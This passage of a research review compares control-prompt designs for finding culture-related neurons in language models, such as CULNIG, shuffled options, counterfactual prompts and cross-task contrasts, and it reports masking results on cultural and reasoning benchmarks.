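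They also rewrote the statements without country names and trained linear classifiers to identify the country from the model's internal vectors. The best macro-F1 score, which weights every country equally, was 53.2%, compared with 4.5% by chance. Scores were above 30% at every layer and improved in later ones, so even the early layers contain cultural information that doesn't depend on the country's name.

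Khanuja and colleagues tested whether the features affect what the model writes by combining those typical of a country and adding them to the model's activations at every layer. Two language models then compared the resulting creative writing with the unmodified model's. Only the unmodified model's prompt named the country. The judges rated the modified model's text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and the rest were ties.

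For Egypt, however, the modified model won only 5 of 25 comparisons and lost 11. It won 13 and lost 5 when the prompt also named Egypt. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the features contain relevant knowledge but don't identify Egypt clearly enough on their own. Here the name helps the model use its cultural knowledge, which is another reason not to treat the two as entirely separate.

Zou and colleagues also report that adding cultural features changes what a model writes about a culture. These features stay the same across paraphrases and task formats, so they are unlikely to depend on a particular wording.

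But a feature can predict a model's answer very well and still have little influence on it. Arif and colleagues gave models false statements about a country's customs and recorded when the models resisted them. In Qwen-3.5-27B, a single sparse-autoencoder feature strongly predicted resistance. Its activation was higher for a randomly chosen resisting answer than for a randomly chosen non-resisting one 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the layer.

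When Arif and colleagues switched this feature off in 200 prompts, the model resisted in 46.2% of its answers, exactly as often as before. Switching it on raised the figure to 49.5%, and tripling its strength didn't raise it further. The interventions changed the wording of most answers, so they weren't too weak to have an effect. When the researchers instead erased the model's internal record of the false statement before layer 24, resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5%.

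Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions in the model's activations carry the decision by that point, and that the feature mostly reflects this decision. The same could be true of a neuron that activates whenever a question mentions Iran. Its activity would show that the model has recognised the country, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that neuron to recall anything about Iran.

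## Other control prompts and what each removes

Deleting the question takes away the country's name, the topic and the work of finding an answer all at once. Researchers can also change a smaller part of the prompt, or a different part, and each choice filters out different neurons. To compare these controls, suppose that four neurons help a model answer C, "fruit", to the question about preschool snacks in the UK:

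- The format neuron helps the model find and write the letter of whichever option it has chosen.
- The name neuron responds to "UK" and passes on which country the question is about.
- The option-word neuron responds to "fruit" and makes that option more likely, whatever the question.
- The fact neuron helps the model recall that preschool children in the UK often eat fruit.

The content-free control removes the option-word neuron, because "fruit" is still among the options. It removes only part of the format neuron's score if the model often guesses a different option, and it leaves the name and fact neurons in place.

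### Leaving out only the country

Yamamoto and colleagues ran CULNIG on Gemma-3-12b-it with NormAd instead of BLEnD, using half of NormAd to find neurons and the other half for testing. They left only the country blank in the control prompt, so the model still had to read a story and judge someone's behaviour. Neurons that help with either should therefore cancel better than they would if the story were missing.

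For the snack question, this control would be a question about what preschool kids eat, with the country left blank. It would still not remove the name neuron. The fact neuron might lose part of its score, because Arif and colleagues found that models tend to follow the customs of English-speaking countries when a prompt names no country. A neuron with an equally useful fact about Iran would probably lose less.

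Of the 7,989 neurons found with NormAd, 1,347 were also among the 8,087 found with BLEnD. Yamamoto and colleagues separately masked the shared neurons, those found only with NormAd, and those found only with BLEnD.

| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd, test half | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 79.7 |
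| All found with BLEnD | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| All found with NormAd | 7,989 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 77.8 |
| Found with both | 1,347 | 55.2 | 73.7 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 79.1 |
| Found only with BLEnD | 6,740 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 51.1 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Found only with NormAd | 6,642 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |

The shared neurons make up about 17% of each set. Two random sets with the same numbers of MLP and attention neurons would share only about 75 neurons. CULNIG's neurons cluster in certain layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but two random sets with the layer distribution of the BLEnD neurons would still share at most about 240.

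The shared neurons also have a large effect on cultural knowledge for their number. Masking them lowered the BLEnD score by 9 points, compared with 13 for the neurons found only with BLEnD, which are five times as numerous. The CommonsenseQA score fell by just 0.6 points, about as much as after masking a much larger random set. However, the score on NormAd fell by only 1.3 points.

Masking the neurons found only with BLEnD lowered the NormAd score by 4.3 points. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can encode both cultural knowledge and values, even when they don't score highly on NormAd prompts. Masking the neurons found only with NormAd lowered the NormAd score by 4.9 points but the BLEnD score by only 2 points. They suspect that some of these neurons are irrelevant, because NormAd supplied only 5,048 prompts, less than half as many as BLEnD, on a narrow subject. The small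 effect on BLEnD suggests that few of these neurons are general name detectors, because a model that couldn't identify the country would do badly on BLEnD too.

The overlap is hard to interpret further because the benchmark and the control both changed. The runs could disagree because etiquette and food habits involve different neurons, because NormAd's answers are numbers and BLEnD's are letters, because the two controls remove different things, or because the scores are noisy. Running BLEnD with a blank country, and NormAd without its stories, would separate the effect of the control from that of the benchmark. Two runs on different halves of BLEnD would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

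Agreement between the runs also can't rule out types of neurons that both controls fail to remove. Both controls should remove many format neurons, so the 1,347 shared neurons are probably not mainly format neurons. But neither removes name detectors, so some of the shared neurons could still be name detectors that CountryRC missed.

### Shuffling the options

Shuffling keeps the question and the four foods but moves the correct answer to a different letter. NeuronLLM, the method in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, asks each question in three different orders. It estimates every MLP neuron's effect on the correct letter with integrated gradients in 16 steps, and adds up the results:

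score for a question = IG(order 1) + IG(order 2) + IG(order 3)

The probability in this calculation is taken over only the four answer letters, so a neuron that raises all four logits equally scores zero, as it would with a logit difference.

Shuffling the answer options is necessary to remove a neuron that always favours C. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.1, whatever their positions. Raising the logit of C then changes the probability of the correct answer at a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when C is correct, and −0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07 when it isn't. If the correct answer takes each of the four positions once, these rates sum to zero. If only three orders are used and C is correct in one of them, the sum is 0.07, a third of the original score.

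Shuffling also reduces the influence of lucky guesses, since a neuron must help in several orders to get a high total. To test the selected neurons, the researchers counted a question as understood only if the model got at least two of its three versions right. Random guessing would meet this standard 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single version.

NeuronLLM scores neurons on five questions per task. It sets aside neurons that rank among the 5,000 most helpful for one question and the 5,000 most harmful for another, then adds up the remaining neurons' scores over the five questions. The researchers tested it on four tasks: classifying names, identifying phrase types, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and CommonsenseQA. They changed 100 neurons at a time, setting helpful ones to zero and doubling harmful ones, and reported the best result from several mixtures of the two. The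 table shows how much accuracy the models lost, as a percentage of their original accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | NeuronLLM | Best rival method | 100 neurons shared between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2% | 23.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 5.4% | 14.5% |

These gains don't show that shuffling works, because the two most recent rival methods also used the summed scores. The closest comparison is between two rivals that score neurons similarly, except that one sums the scores and the other counts how often a neuron scores highly. Summing did much more damage in Llama 2 7B (30.3% against 12.8%) but slightly less in the other two models.

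The last column suggests that many format neurons remain after the shuffling. In Baichuan, changing neurons shared between tasks did nearly as much damage as changing those selected for each task. Film reviews and phrase types share little content, so many of the shared neurons probably help with the prompt's format. Llama 2 7B ended with accuracies between 19% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have lost the relevant knowledge or just the ability to match options to letters.

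Shuffling would remove none of the four neurons in the snack example, because none of them favours a particular letter. It is therefore a useful addition to a subtracted control, but it doesn't replace one.

### A matched question that needs no cultural knowledge

A third approach keeps the country, the format and the options, but replaces the cultural question with one the model can answer from the prompt. For example, the control could be "A nursery in the UK served fruit, and one in Iran served cookies. What did the children in the UK eat?" The model would still have to interpret a question, find the matching option and write C, so the format neuron should have the same role in both prompts.

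The passage has to mention a second country so that the model needs the name to choose between fruit and cookies. If the passage mentioned only the UK, the model could answer without using the name. The name neuron would be just as active, but its attribution score would be close to zero, so the subtraction would not remove it.

The fact neuron could lose some of its score because the passage agrees with what the model already knows about British children. Changing the passage so that the British nursery served eggs would prevent this. But the option-word neuron would then no longer help with the control's answer, so the control would not remove it. Using both versions would show which neurons' scores depend on the choice of passage.

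The passage must not be too easy, either, because near-certain answers would shrink the control scores, as with CountryRC. Measuring logit differences would avoid this. Even a well-designed passage would not remove neurons that help the model recall facts of any kind, because the passage supplies the answer. A non-cultural question that requires recall could remove them, but it would need different options if none of the four foods answered it.

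### The same question about another country

Researchers could also change only "the UK" to "Iran" in the snack question. Suppose this changes the correct answer from fruit to cookie, and so the letter from C to A. Researchers call such a prompt a counterfactual when they use activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses a faster approximation called attribution patching. It scores each neuron as

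score = (a_original − a_counterfactual) × gradient

where a is the neuron's activation and the gradient measures its effect on the logit difference between the two answers. CULNIG instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then subtracts:

subtracted score = a_full × gradient_full − a_control × gradient_control

Suppose a format neuron has an activation of 2.0 in both prompts, with a gradient of 0.05 on the full prompt and 0.02 on the control. Leaving aside its weights and its maximum over tokens, CULNIG multiplies activation by gradient for each prompt and then subtracts, which gives 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. Attribution patching subtracts the activations first, so the neuron scores zero whatever the gradients are. This avoids the problem that a format neuron contributes more when the model knows which option is right.

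The option-word neuron also scores zero if it responds to "fruit" equally in both prompts. The name neuron remains because it responds to "UK" and not to "Iran". The fact neuron also remains. A neuron that helps the model recall eating habits in every country may be equally active in both prompts and therefore be removed. This control can help find neurons for British culture, but it is a poor way to find culture-general neurons.

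A counterfactual control prompt also fails to remove neurons tied to a particular answer letter. A neuron that is active only when the model is about to write C has different activations in the two prompts, so it gets a high score. Reordering the options doesn't cancel this score, because when the original answer is A and the counterfactual answer is C, the activation difference and the gradient are both negative and their product is still positive. Asking the model to answer in words would remove the letters, but a neuron that promotes the word "fruit" would then remain.

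A looser version compares different questions about many countries. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, the researchers recorded how often each neuron had a positive activation on English questions about images from 25 cultural groups. Their ConAct method assigns a neuron to the culture with the highest frequency and scores it by the gap to the second highest:

margin = highest frequency − second-highest frequency

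A neuron that is equally active for every culture has a margin of zero, so most format neurons should drop out. But a neuron that is positive on 30% of tokens for Mexico, 29% for Spain and 5% for every other culture has a margin of only 1 percentage point. ConAct would rank it below a neuron with 12% for Mexico and 5% for the rest, although the first neuron may encode knowledge that applies to both Mexico and Spain.

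### Comparing whole tasks

Researchers can also test whether neurons found for one task matter for others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* covers 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of minimal pairs, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the correct answer. They used the contrast between tasks only to test these neurons, not to select them.

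On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of all the neurons selected for either task, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then had the model perform one task while they replaced the activations of neurons found for another task with the values those neurons would have had on the performed task's counterfactual prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 when they didn't.

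| Domain of the changed neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was significant in every domain except social reasoning. The difference also depends on the method. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to zero, as CULNIG does, lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 8.5 points within a domain, still more than the 0.6 or 0.7 points lost elsewhere. Selecting more neurons made the effects less specific to the domain. With counterfactual activations, the loss within a domain was nine times the loss in other domains for the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, but less than five times for the top 1%, the share that CULNIG keeps.

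Shared wording could explain some of this pattern, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. The researchers therefore tested whether prompt similarity predicts which tasks share neurons. Grouping tasks by their neurons matched the four domains well, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by text similarity scored at most 0.39 across four measures. GPT-2 Small, which fails at most of the reasoning tasks, showed little sign of any domain except language. Both results suggest that the neurons do more than respond to vocabulary.

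Other contrasts between tasks have been much less successful at finding neurons that matter. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. To find units for reasoning about other minds, it compared a model's activations on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. To find units for mathematics, it compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic.

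The study covered 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units reduced performance the most. Zeroing the mathematics units hurt performance on all three tests of reasoning about minds more than zeroing the units selected for that reasoning.

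Similar contrasts have worked better in other studies. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports experiments on 20 models, with the least active units as the comparison. Units selected for reasoning about minds were generally causally involved in understanding implied meaning. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), masking the top 0.5% of units for grammar lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units masked, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units the researchers had chosen.

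Jamaa and colleagues selected units by activation, used only 20 stories, and studied the outputs of whole layers. The 46-task study used gradients, hundreds or thousands of pairs for most tasks, and individual MLP neurons. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. CULNIG also uses gradients and many prompts, so Jamaa and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to it directly. Their result still shows that even a carefully matched contrast can select units that matter no more than random ones, so masking is essential for every control discussed here.

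A contrast with another task might pair the snack question with a physics question that has the same instruction but different options. The format neuron would help with both questions and cancel out. The other three neurons would remain, because the physics question involves neither the UK nor fruit.

The final table lists the predicted effect of each control on the four neurons, based on how they work in the example. Real neurons may combine several of these roles.

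| Control | What stays the same | Format | Name | Option word | Fact | Main confound left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question deleted | Instruction and options | Partly removed | Kept | Removed | Kept | Names, understanding the question |
| Country left blank | Everything except the name | Partly removed | Kept | Removed | Partly removed if the model assumes the UK | Names |
| Options shuffled | Question and option words | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Matching options to letters, names |
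| Matched passage question | Country, instruction and options | Removed | Removed if the passage has two countries | Removed if the answer is still fruit | Partly removed if the answer is still fruit | General recall of facts |
| Same question, another country | Everything except the name | Removed | Kept | Removed | Kept | Names, particular answer letters |
| Different task | Instruction and answer format | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Names, vocabulary, general knowledge of the subject |
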